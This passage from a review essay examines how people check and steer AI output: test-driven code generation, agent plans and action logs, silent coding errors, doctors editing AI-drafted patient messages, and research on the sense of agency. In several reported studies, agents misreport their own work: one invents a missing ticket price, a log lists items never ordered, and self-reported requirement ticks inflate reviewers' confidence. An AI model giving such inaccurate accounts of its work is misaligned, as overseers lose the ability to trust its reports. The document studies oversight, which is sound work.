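Confirming tests reliably improved the programmers' decisions, and both kinds of test reduced their workload. The differences in time could be due to chance. Cutting the list of programs from five to three or four explains only part of the improvement, since it raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the tests also gave people concrete examples to reason with. But the researchers had selected tests that would each expose one or two faulty programs, and a tool with less useful tests would help less.

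People also found it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply their own said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it.

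The system follows a user's answer about a test exactly, which makes correct answers more useful but wrong ones especially damaging. After a wrong answer, it discards every correct program, and the user never sees them. The researchers recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

Simulations can hide this problem. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on a large set of short programming problems with a simulated user who never made mistakes. With GPT-4-32k, one of the models tested, the share of problems solved rose from 67% to 82% after the simulated user judged one test, and to 85% if the user also supplied the right output when the test was wrong. Real programmers did worse on average when supplying outputs too, although that difference was not reliable. The models used in the simulation are now long out of date.

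Earlier work suggests that the burden on users could be modest. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of problems and 1.5 on another to find a test that matched what the user wanted. It is less clear how many tests a person should confirm on a larger project. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing a few well-chosen questions with approval of every test, to see how many errors each extra interruption prevents.

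### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a language model writes tests after the code, the tests often repeat the code's assumptions and miss its defects. If the code removes duplicates in the wrong way, the tests may check for that same wrong result and pass. A person who sees every test pass may then trust the incorrect program more.

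Some developers now have coding agents work from a written specification of what the software should do. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) explains that developers or agents write these specifications, which agents then use to plan, write and check the code. Unlike instructions in a chat, a specification remains available for colleagues to review.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers should check the specification instead of every line of generated code, because an error in the specification will reappear in every version of the program made from it. This is a strong form of the usual argument for checking early, but it depends on the agent following the specification, and a computer cannot directly test code against ordinary prose. Lahiri therefore favours specifications that a computer can check, from simple tests to formal logic.

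A checkable specification can still be wrong, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether it is right. Experts can also miss gaps. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

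An automated check found the gap by taking examples with known answers, replacing the right answers with wrong ones, and testing whether the specification rejected them. A reviewer could test an ordinary plan similarly by asking what bad result would still satisfy every step. For the school-meals outline, one such result is a report on the prices parents pay, which would satisfy the heading "Trends in meal costs".

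### Going back to the plan after seeing a result

Participants in the everyday-tasks experiment could not change the plan once the agent had started, but other systems allow such changes. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an AI agent write a plan together, divide up the steps, and alternate between planning and doing the work. The plan stays in the document and shows the progress made so far.

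*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that lets the user help write its plan and can ask for help when it gets stuck. The developers tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with two kinds of simulated user. One was a more capable model than the agent, and the other was equally capable but had extra information about the task. A person can improve a plan in either way. For example, the council officer may know less than the agent about research methods, but knows which meaning of "cost" the report needs.

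People sometimes use that knowledge only after they have seen an answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, and some of them changed the plan after the agent had given what it called its final answer. Several of the data analysts had also wanted to postpone their corrections, and one said they "just want to see the result first and then trim it".

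Running a plan before correcting it makes sense when a trial run is quick and inexpensive. The result can reveal a problem that the plan leaves out, and the user can then conveniently correct it in the plan. He and colleagues suggest a similar approach for everyday tasks, in which the agent could first carry out the whole plan in a simulation so that people could see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. The approach is less suitable if the first run is slow or expensive, or if the agent would do something irreversible, such as transferring money, without simulating it first.

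### Scripts, designs and storyboards

Creative projects often have several intermediate structures. An animated film usually begins with a concept, followed by a script, character designs and a storyboard (a sequence of sketches showing how the film will unfold). *AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with a separate workspace for each of these four stages. A main agent coordinates several specialised ones, and the user can select a single element, such as a character, and ask for changes to it alone.

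Sixteen professional animators and directors developed one short film concept with AnimAgents and another with a single chat agent that used the same AI models. They rated AnimAgents higher for coordinating the stages and keeping the story and visual style consistent, and they finished about 13% faster with it. But their ratings of whether they had full creative control did not differ reliably between the two systems. Some complained that the main agent in AnimAgents misinterpreted their requests, for example by producing a character design when asked for a key image of the film.

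Participants also sent more messages about the overall direction or the next stage, an average of 6.0 per session compared with 2.3 to the single agent. Wang and colleagues report slightly fewer corrections, 8.2 per session compared with 8.9. Corrections fell from 40% to 30% of all messages mainly because people sent more messages of other kinds.

The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from checking the work between stages, because AnimAgents also had specialised agents, better organised workspaces and a history of earlier versions, all of which the single agent lacked. The researchers also did not measure correctness, which would be difficult for an original film. In one clear failure to follow an intermediate structure, the shot list a participant requested departed from the complete script they had supplied.

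Fixed stages can also hinder people's work. One animator usually began by sketching a storyboard, but the system required the story to be finished first. Others found that the single agent gave them more ideas, though the ideas were easier to lose track of. A sequence of approvals suits people who make decisions in the order the system follows.

The value of a storyboard also depended on what it was for. Four professionals used AnimAgents in their own projects for a week. A director making a one-minute laptop advertisement produced several storyboards in a day instead of a week. Some frames were unusable, but the storyboards were good enough to discuss with the client. A director working on an original series found the images impressively consistent but the story outlines weak, because they did not explain what could realistically turn a character bad.

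## Experiments on checking and editing finished output

A finished output contains all the system's uncorrected mistakes, including any it made after a person approved the plan. A reviewer has to notice each mistake and then fix it. Direct editing makes mistakes easier to fix but may not help people notice them. The council officer could spend all afternoon finding one wrong figure among two hundred others, even though correcting it takes seconds.

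In the simple model of a single check, the repair rate *c* is the share of mistakes the reviewer notices multiplied by the share of noticed mistakes the reviewer fixes. A reviewer who notices 40% of mistakes can't repair more than 40%, however good the editing tools are. Teachers who edited icons directly got nearly every count right, but a missing cupcake icon is much easier to notice than a mistake in a program, a research answer or a medical message.

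### Silent errors in computer code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. For each person, the agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a silent error in two, and code that failed visibly in two. Automatic checks passed the code with silent errors and rejected the code with visible ones. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

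One program was supposed to total each member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. The table shows how far they got with each one.

| What the participant did | Silent errors |
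|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the error through a specific check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so most were not simply careless. But in 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced any evidence of the error. Some had asked the agent to check its own code, and an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks. Similarly, language models that write tests after the code often repeat the code's assumptions.

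Fixing errors was much easier than finding them. Participants recognised 30 of the 71 errors through specific checks and fixed 26 of those. Fixing all 30 would have raised the total number fixed only from 28 to 32, whereas recognising all 71 and fixing them at the same rate would have raised it to about 62.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they didn't. But these ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not necessarily check more than others.

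Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they dealt with the silent error (10.8 minutes) as on tasks in which they didn't (5.8 minutes). Some of that time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that longer checking alone would have worked. They spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones, so a system could not have used them to tell when a reviewer had stopped paying attention.

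Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### What a visible failure changes

People readily recognised the visible failures, though Dissanayake and colleagues do not give a percentage. These failures were almost impossible to overlook, because a comment explained the problem and participants could not continue until the code passed. The study is good evidence that a clear warning helps, but it doesn't show how well people would respond to a vague one, such as an unexplained crash.

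A visible failure may also make people check the next piece of work more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants were no better at fixing silent errors after a visible failure than before one.

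Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised errors much more often. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions".

Feedback would probably produce a smaller improvement at work than it did in this experiment. Reviewers rarely learn so quickly which of their last three decisions were wrong, and participants had good reason to be suspicious because the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. Seeing errors may still make people more careful in ordinary use. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, those who had seen AI errors reported more complete checking.

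### Reviewing an agent's record of its steps

After an agent finishes, a reviewer can often read a log of its actions as well as its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies on how to present such a log, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

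The log could also be wrong. In one pizza order, it listed three items when the agent had put only two in the cart, and the participant believed the log. Many participants focused on the final answer or looked at the log only if something in the answer seemed odd. They can catch visible errors this way, but an invented ticket price in a plausible calculation gives them no reason to look further.

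The log was also long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written explanation of the answer, with links to the screenshots behind it
- a specification listing the requirements the agent had met and the assumptions it had made

For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the user did not want to bring guests. With each display, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

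| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification but also took longest with it. The evidence that it was the best display is weak, because each display had its own three questions and the flowchart's may have been harder. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict on some questions.

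Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible list of steps does not show whether the agent carried out each one properly, and a flowchart leaves out most of the details that would. But participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process. They went back to the full log eight times while using the specification, twice as often as with the flowchart.

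The final design combined the specification with the full log. Selecting a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. A tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the original log. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original log | New design |
|---|---|---|
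| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected fewer right answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, but rejected two right answers with the original log and none with the new design. They were more confident about the 11 wrong answers they accepted with the new design, so those answers did more damage to their judgement of their own work.

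With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the designs that would matter to someone with less time.

The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers made the displays by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a green tick. Several participants also noticed that they could check the facts the agent had found but not whether it had searched thoroughly enough.

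### Doctors editing replies to patients

Testing doctors is important because they know the subject and their mistakes can harm people. In a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

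Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each of these drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four of the 20 doctors must have edited each draft but left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't show that a person has checked the text. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

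Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. The simulation can't confirm this, because it did not compare different error rates. If sound drafts do reduce vigilance and serious errors are rarer in real drafts, as they might be, each error would be harder to notice. But doctors answering real patients would have more at stake and might know the patients' medical histories.

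In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. The similarity is surprising because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a busy clinician can find an omission only by going beyond the patient's message and applying another checklist unprompted.

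Language models do not seem ready to take over that part of the work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were much worse at spotting omissions than errors. Rewording the instructions and having the model vote several times did not make it good enough at spotting omissions to be usable. The comparison with doctors is approximate, because the doctors were reviewing messages rather than notes.

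Experience reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were choosing a rating rather than editing text, so these results are only indirect evidence about how people check drafts.

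No one seems to have directly replicated the doctors' simulation, but a later experiment compared ways of correcting drafts. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in each of three ways: writing the answers themselves, editing GPT-4o's drafts directly, and telling the model how to change its drafts. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

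| | Write unaided | Edit the draft | Instruct the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing was the fastest method, but only because doctors left most drafts unchanged. Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they did not change, roughly enough time to read a short paragraph once.

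Doctors accepted some drafts that did not say what they would have said. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice to wait one because it was "not completely wrong". The advice may still have been acceptable by an outside standard. Another doctor worried that reading such drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

Answers that began as drafts scored higher than unaided ones for accuracy, completeness and safety, which is a reason not to treat every unchanged draft as a failure. Length may explain part of the difference, because unaided answers averaged 90 characters and the others more than 330. The doctors who wrote unaided had also worried about forgetting something. Sharma and colleagues did not plant any errors, so the study can't show how many the doctors missed.

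When doctors wanted a change, editing the answer directly was more precise than instructing the model. The model misread five requests, once deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third. Highlighted changes and a button to restore the previous version helped the doctors recover. Direct editing had a smaller drawback, as nine of the edited answers contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. The answers the model revised had none of these problems, because it smoothed the text around each change.

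Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing can take even longer than writing, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies but did not time doctors as they edited, so their result is better evidence that drafts need changes than of how long the changes take.

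### Earlier work on summaries and translations

Experiments with older systems measured more clearly whether editing a draft is better than starting from scratch. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had 72 experienced writers summarise either Reddit posts or British news articles. Some wrote without help, some edited summaries by the AI model Pegasus, and others edited summaries by people. The editors did not know where the drafts had come from. A separate group rated the results from 1 to 7.

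| | Reddit: rating | Reddit: minutes | News: rating | News: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write unaided | 5.76 | 2.7 | 5.58 | 4.1 |
| Edit the AI summary | 5.48 | 2.7 | 5.31 | 3.5 |
| Edit the human summary | 5.28 | 3.3 | 5.39 | 4.1 |
| AI summary, unedited | 4.65 | – | 4.19 | – |
| Human summary, unedited | 4.35 | – | 4.47 | – |

Editing improved every kind of draft, but it never produced better summaries than writing unaided. For Reddit posts, it produced reliably worse ones. The time saved on news articles could be due to chance.

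The human-written Reddit summaries were the most troublesome drafts. The posters had written them, and many included details that were not in the post. An editor had to compare the two texts to discover this. Editing these summaries took reliably longer than writing new ones, so a bad draft can waste time even when the source is only 240 words long.

The amount of editing also wasn't strongly related to the quality of the draft. Some people rewrote good summaries to suit their own style, while others barely changed bad ones. A company that used the number of edits to judge how good its AI drafts were, or how carefully its staff checked them, could easily be misled.

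One participant avoided the drafts' influence by writing a summary before looking at the one provided. This gives the reviewer an independent summary to compare with the draft, but it gives up most of the time a draft could save. Lai and colleagues suggest that future tools could let people choose whether to see a draft before or after writing their own.

Translators have edited machine output, or "post-edited" it, for much longer. Research reviewed by Lai and colleagues found that post-editing makes translators more productive and can improve the translation, particularly when the machine's version is good. Longer passages can take more mental effort because the translator has to find the errors and plan how to correct them.

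Interactive translation tools reduce the amount a translator has to judge at once. Each time the translator types a correction, the tool keeps the text up to that point and suggests a new ending for the sentence. In post-editing, the translator starts with a complete sentence or passage and can see how it fits together, but has to find every problem in it. The interactive method replaces this one late review with many small ones, but the translator has to read a new suggestion after each correction.

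Unaided writers produced the highest-rated summaries in 2022, whereas the eye doctors' unaided answers were rated worst in 2025. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but this change is what one would expect as models improve. When drafts are better than what most people would write, reviewers are mainly useful for catching the occasional serious error. Outputs have also grown longer. An editor could reread the whole of a short article that Pegasus had condensed into a sentence or two, but few people could reread every source behind a twelve-page research report.

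### Outputs that people can check reliably

Late review works best when errors are visible, there is an outside standard to judge them by, and the reviewer can check the output in small units. The programming experiment shows how much visibility matters. All the errors passed the automatic checks, but participants fixed 75% of the billing errors and only 8% of the errors in a program that merged overlapping class times. That program wrongly joined two classes when one began exactly as the other ended, and a participant who did not think to try that case would probably see nothing wrong. Average confidence was high on both tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1 out of 5.

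A test can reveal an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, but only if it covers the case where the error occurs. This is probably part of why programmers chose the right program far more often after confirming a few tests.

Reviewers can use an outside standard to decide what counts as an error. For example, a word problem specifies how many cupcakes a picture should contain, and the billing instructions specified what a refund should do. The aquarium question had no such standard because ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. Without a standard, reviewers may judge by whether the answer or the process seems reasonable, and they can miss mistakes that are fluently presented.

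Output is easier to check and repair when it is divided into small units. A teacher can count the cupcakes on one tray and delete one icon without changing the rest. By contrast, an eye doctor called an eight-line draft "a maze of information". But reviewers can also focus too much on the units that are easy to check. In the final study of agent logs, participants often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, and missed errors in other parts of the process.

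Even when an output has all these features, reviewers need to look at the right part of it. The misspelled medication name was a single word, visible on the page and easy to check against any drug list, but at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed it. A spelling checker with a list of medicines could have flagged it, leaving the doctors more time for errors that require medical judgement.

Omissions, such as the council's spending in the school-meals report, are hard to catch because they don't appear in the output. The officer could check the draft against a list of what the report must contain, which would help most if the officer wrote it before opening the draft. If the agent wrote the list and checked off the items itself, it might repeat its misreading of "cost".

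## How the sense of agency is measured and what changes it

The officer's sense of being in charge of writing the school-meals report has no published value to check it against, unlike the figures in the report. Researchers ask people to rate that feeling, interview them about it, or infer it from how they judge the time between an action and its effect.

### Ratings, interviews and judgements of time

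A rating scale usually asks people, after the event, how much they felt in control or how much they caused an outcome. The answers are easy to compare between tools, and the question can name the exact outcome of interest. But Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) note in *Action and perception in social contexts* that many researchers see such ratings mainly as inferences from how well the result matched the person's intention. A teacher who gets six cupcakes by luck may therefore give a high rating. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (2019) warns that people may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, as the users of the Proactive Co-Creator may have done, and that the question itself may change their sense of agency.

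Interviews can show what people mean by control. One writer may mean a slider and another the freedom to delete a paragraph, and a single score would hide that difference. But interviews are a poor way to measure how much more control one tool gives than another, and people do not always know what shaped their feelings.

The third approach measures the sense of agency through people's judgments of time, without asking them about agency. When people deliberately do something that has a clear effect, they tend to judge the action and the effect as closer together than they were, which psychologists call intentional binding. For example, if a tone sounds 400 milliseconds after a key press, someone who chose to press the key might estimate the gap at 350 milliseconds, while someone whose finger moved involuntarily might estimate it at 450.

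Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, describe two ways to measure binding. People either watch a clock and report when they acted or when they noticed the effect, or they estimate the time between the two. The clock method shows which event has shifted in people's perception, but it is slow and interferes with visual tasks. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) suggests that the clock method is also more reliable.

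Binding is hard to fake because few participants would guess what their time estimates are for, but it is less certain that binding measures agency. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) compared tones that people triggered with tones that a computer triggered. They found both binding and a second implicit effect, in which people perceive the results of their own actions as weaker. But people who showed more of one effect did not reliably show more of the other, and neither effect correlated with agency ratings. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) likewise found no reliable correlation between binding and questionnaire scores.

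One explanation is that people have an unreflective feeling of agency while they act and form a separate judgement of agency afterwards. The two seem to draw on different information. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (2012), binding grew stronger the more often an action had just produced its effect, but people's explicit predictions followed a different pattern. Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), in *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, varied how reliably an action had worked in the past. Removing a short break between the past trials and the current ones reversed the effect of past reliability on agency ratings but not on binding. Another explanation is that time estimates are noisy, and noisy measures correlate weakly even when they reflect the same thing.

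### Telling a computer to act

Most of this research concerns people acting alone. Pfister and colleagues studied pairs, in which one person's key press prompted a second person to press another key. The first person showed binding for the second person's action, but not for the effect of that action. Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer.

In the first experiment, 35 people (after one exclusion) pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. Each gap between events lasted 200 to 700 milliseconds. In half of the 120 rounds, people pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. After each round, they estimated one of the three gaps.

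People underestimated the gap between the key press and the beep, a sign that they felt agency over the beep. They overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement, which suggests they felt no agency over the final outcome. The result for the middle gap was inconclusive, and choosing the direction made no measurable difference to how people judged any of the three gaps.

The square's movement in the first experiment had no consequences, and few real computers beep before carrying out an instruction. Didion and colleagues therefore made the second experiment a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points, and the voice now responded directly to the key press. The 47 people whose data they analysed also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

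| | Arrow key | Space bar |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the direction | The person | The computer, at random |
| Binding between key press and voice | Yes | Yes |
| Binding between voice and movement | No | No |
| Ratings of having caused the movement | Mostly high | Mostly low |

People gave low ratings after pressing the space bar, whether the ghost won or lost points, so having a choice seems to have mattered more than a good result. Their ratings were sensible, because they took credit for the movement when they had chosen its direction, but their time estimates did not differ in this way.

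The evidence that people lacked a feeling of agency over the final outcome is weaker than it looks. Participants never estimated the whole time from the key press to the movement. The last gap began with the computer's voice, so estimates of it are only indirect evidence about the person's own action. Didion and colleagues analysed the errors that remained after adjusting for the true length of each gap. These errors normally average about zero across all the gaps, so comparing them with zero can show that binding was weaker for one gap than another, but not that it was absent. In the first experiment, the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern, so the decline in binding from the first gap to the last is probably real.

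### From a key press to a long pipeline

A specific prompt is a little like the arrow key. If the experiments apply here, the officer might conclude on reflection that they had brought the report about, without feeling in the moment that they had done it. An editable outline would respond to the officer at once. But any sense of agency this produced would be over the outline, and the experiments give no evidence that it would carry over to a draft that arrives ten minutes later.

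The ghost task is very different from producing a report, though. The gaps in the experiments lasted less than a second, and nobody can judge a ten-minute wait to within 50 milliseconds, so binding may not be useful for studying long runs. The computer responded to the arrow key exactly as instructed, whereas a generative system interprets a request and fills in what it leaves out. Writing a careful prompt also takes more thought than pressing a key. The experiments did not compare people who intervened at different stages, so they don't show that checking the plan restores a sense of agency.

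The amount of help may matter as much as the number of steps. Didion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Coyle's group in which a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, while a lot reduced it even when it helped them reach their goals.

### Where writers locate control

People using the same system can also feel in control at different points. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 people, half of them professional creative writers, after each had spent 15 minutes writing with an AI. The AI always continued the text with another paragraph, and only the interface differed. One version had menus and sliders, another looked like a chat with a robot, and the third had a single sparkling button.

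Some writers felt in control because of the buttons and settings they used before the AI wrote anything. Others steered the AI through the text they had already written, which it continued. A third group felt in control because they could delete and rewrite the AI's output. One of them said they were "obviously still in control of the piece" after cutting a few sentences. Control through editing depended on how people normally worked. It came easily to those who edit as they write, but a novelist who liked to improvise wanted suitable text from the AI without having to explain the intention first.

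Carrera and colleagues disconnected the "Creativity" and "Verbosity" sliders, along with the menus, so that every version would behave the same way. One writer still said that being able to change the settings made users more confident, while another noticed that the sliders "didn't really seem to make much difference".

The writers' sense of ownership also had several sources. The non-professionals tended to base it on who had supplied the ideas, and the professionals on the words and style. Some writers would not call a text theirs until they had worked hard on it. One professional compared the AI to a 1950s pancake mix that needed only water. Buyers felt they were cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg, which was unnecessary but made the pancakes feel home-made.

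An approval button can give users a misleading sense of ownership, and so can effort. An officer who has spent an hour on the citations may feel that the report is theirs even though it still answers the wrong question.

The study had only six people per interface, so it shows the range of views better than their causes. Carrera and colleagues suggest that the chat version led writers to value ideas over sentences, but one of the people they quote in support had used the slider version.

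### How designers divide agency

Designers also decide how much initiative to leave to the system. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of research on human–AI co-creation, sorted 106 systems by how the AI behaved:

| The AI's role | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passive: acts only when the user calls on it | 18 |
| Reactive: responds to what the user does | 34 |
| Semi-active: starts acting under certain conditions | 12 |
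| Proactive: acts on its own initiative | 9 |
| Co-operative: works alongside the user | 33 |

The counts are rough because the review's definitions shift. It later describes passive systems as ones that subtly influence how people work together, and semi-active systems as ones that help on request. The review covers papers only up to August 2024, before most of today's long-running agents were released.

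Zhang and colleagues describe how agency is divided by who has authority, whether that authority is fixed or shifts during the work, and how detailed the decisions are. The council might give the officer fixed authority over the outline, or the system might prompt the officer for a decision only when its confidence is low. The officer might choose only the report's main question, or might choose every heading. These distinctions don't determine when decisions are made, since a person can make detailed decisions about either an outline or a finished draft.

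The review suggests that finer control can increase users' agency, but it catalogues designs rather than comparing how people felt using them. Some experiments on forecasting suggest that very little control may be enough.

### A small adjustment to a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal issue 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict American high-school students' rankings on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model.

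| Change allowed | First experiment (288 people) | Second experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move its forecasts by only two percentiles as when they could move them by ten, though a change of two could hardly matter when the typical error was 17.5. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than those who could not, mainly because fewer of them rejected the model in favour of their own worse guesses.

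The third experiment, with 818 people, removed that choice for the first ten forecasts. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. The two groups that could make adjustments were about equally satisfied, and both were more satisfied than the group that could not. But the people who could adjust freely made reliably larger errors than those who could not adjust at all.

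Having had control also made people more willing to give it up. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. The second group may have been less willing partly because they had made no forecasts themselves and so had not seen how inaccurate their own would be.

Later tests mostly support the finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not adjust them. Graphs of how the model worked made no reliable difference. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not adjust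 the model, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free adjustment. The model's own average error was about 80, so being able to adjust the model brought people closer to its accuracy, but on average they still did worse than the model alone.

In another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) reported difficulty reproducing the original result and only partly confirmed it. They also tested giving people control before the forecast. People were more willing to use a model if they had chosen its type of algorithm, but not if they had changed the factors it considered. Giving people control both before and after the forecast was no more effective than either alone.

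All these experiments used statistical models that produce a single number, and measured whether people would use a model rather than whether they felt in control. They are good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use a model, but only indirect evidence about the sense of agency in generative work.

### Whether felt control is worth having without better results

The main argument for felt control is about responsibility, because an officer who feels they had no part in producing a report has little reason to answer for its mistakes. Didion and colleagues therefore want systems to make people stop and consider their part in the outcome, perhaps by adding a deliberate obstacle, though they have not tested one. The argument has better support from people's judgements than from their time estimates, an implicit measure whose relevance to responsibility is unclear according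 to *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*.

A poem or a wedding speech has no outside standard of correctness, and the writer may want it above all to be their own work. In that case, feeling in control is part of the result. Dietvorst and colleagues make the more practical argument that it may be worth letting people make some harmful adjustments if that persuades them to use a good model.

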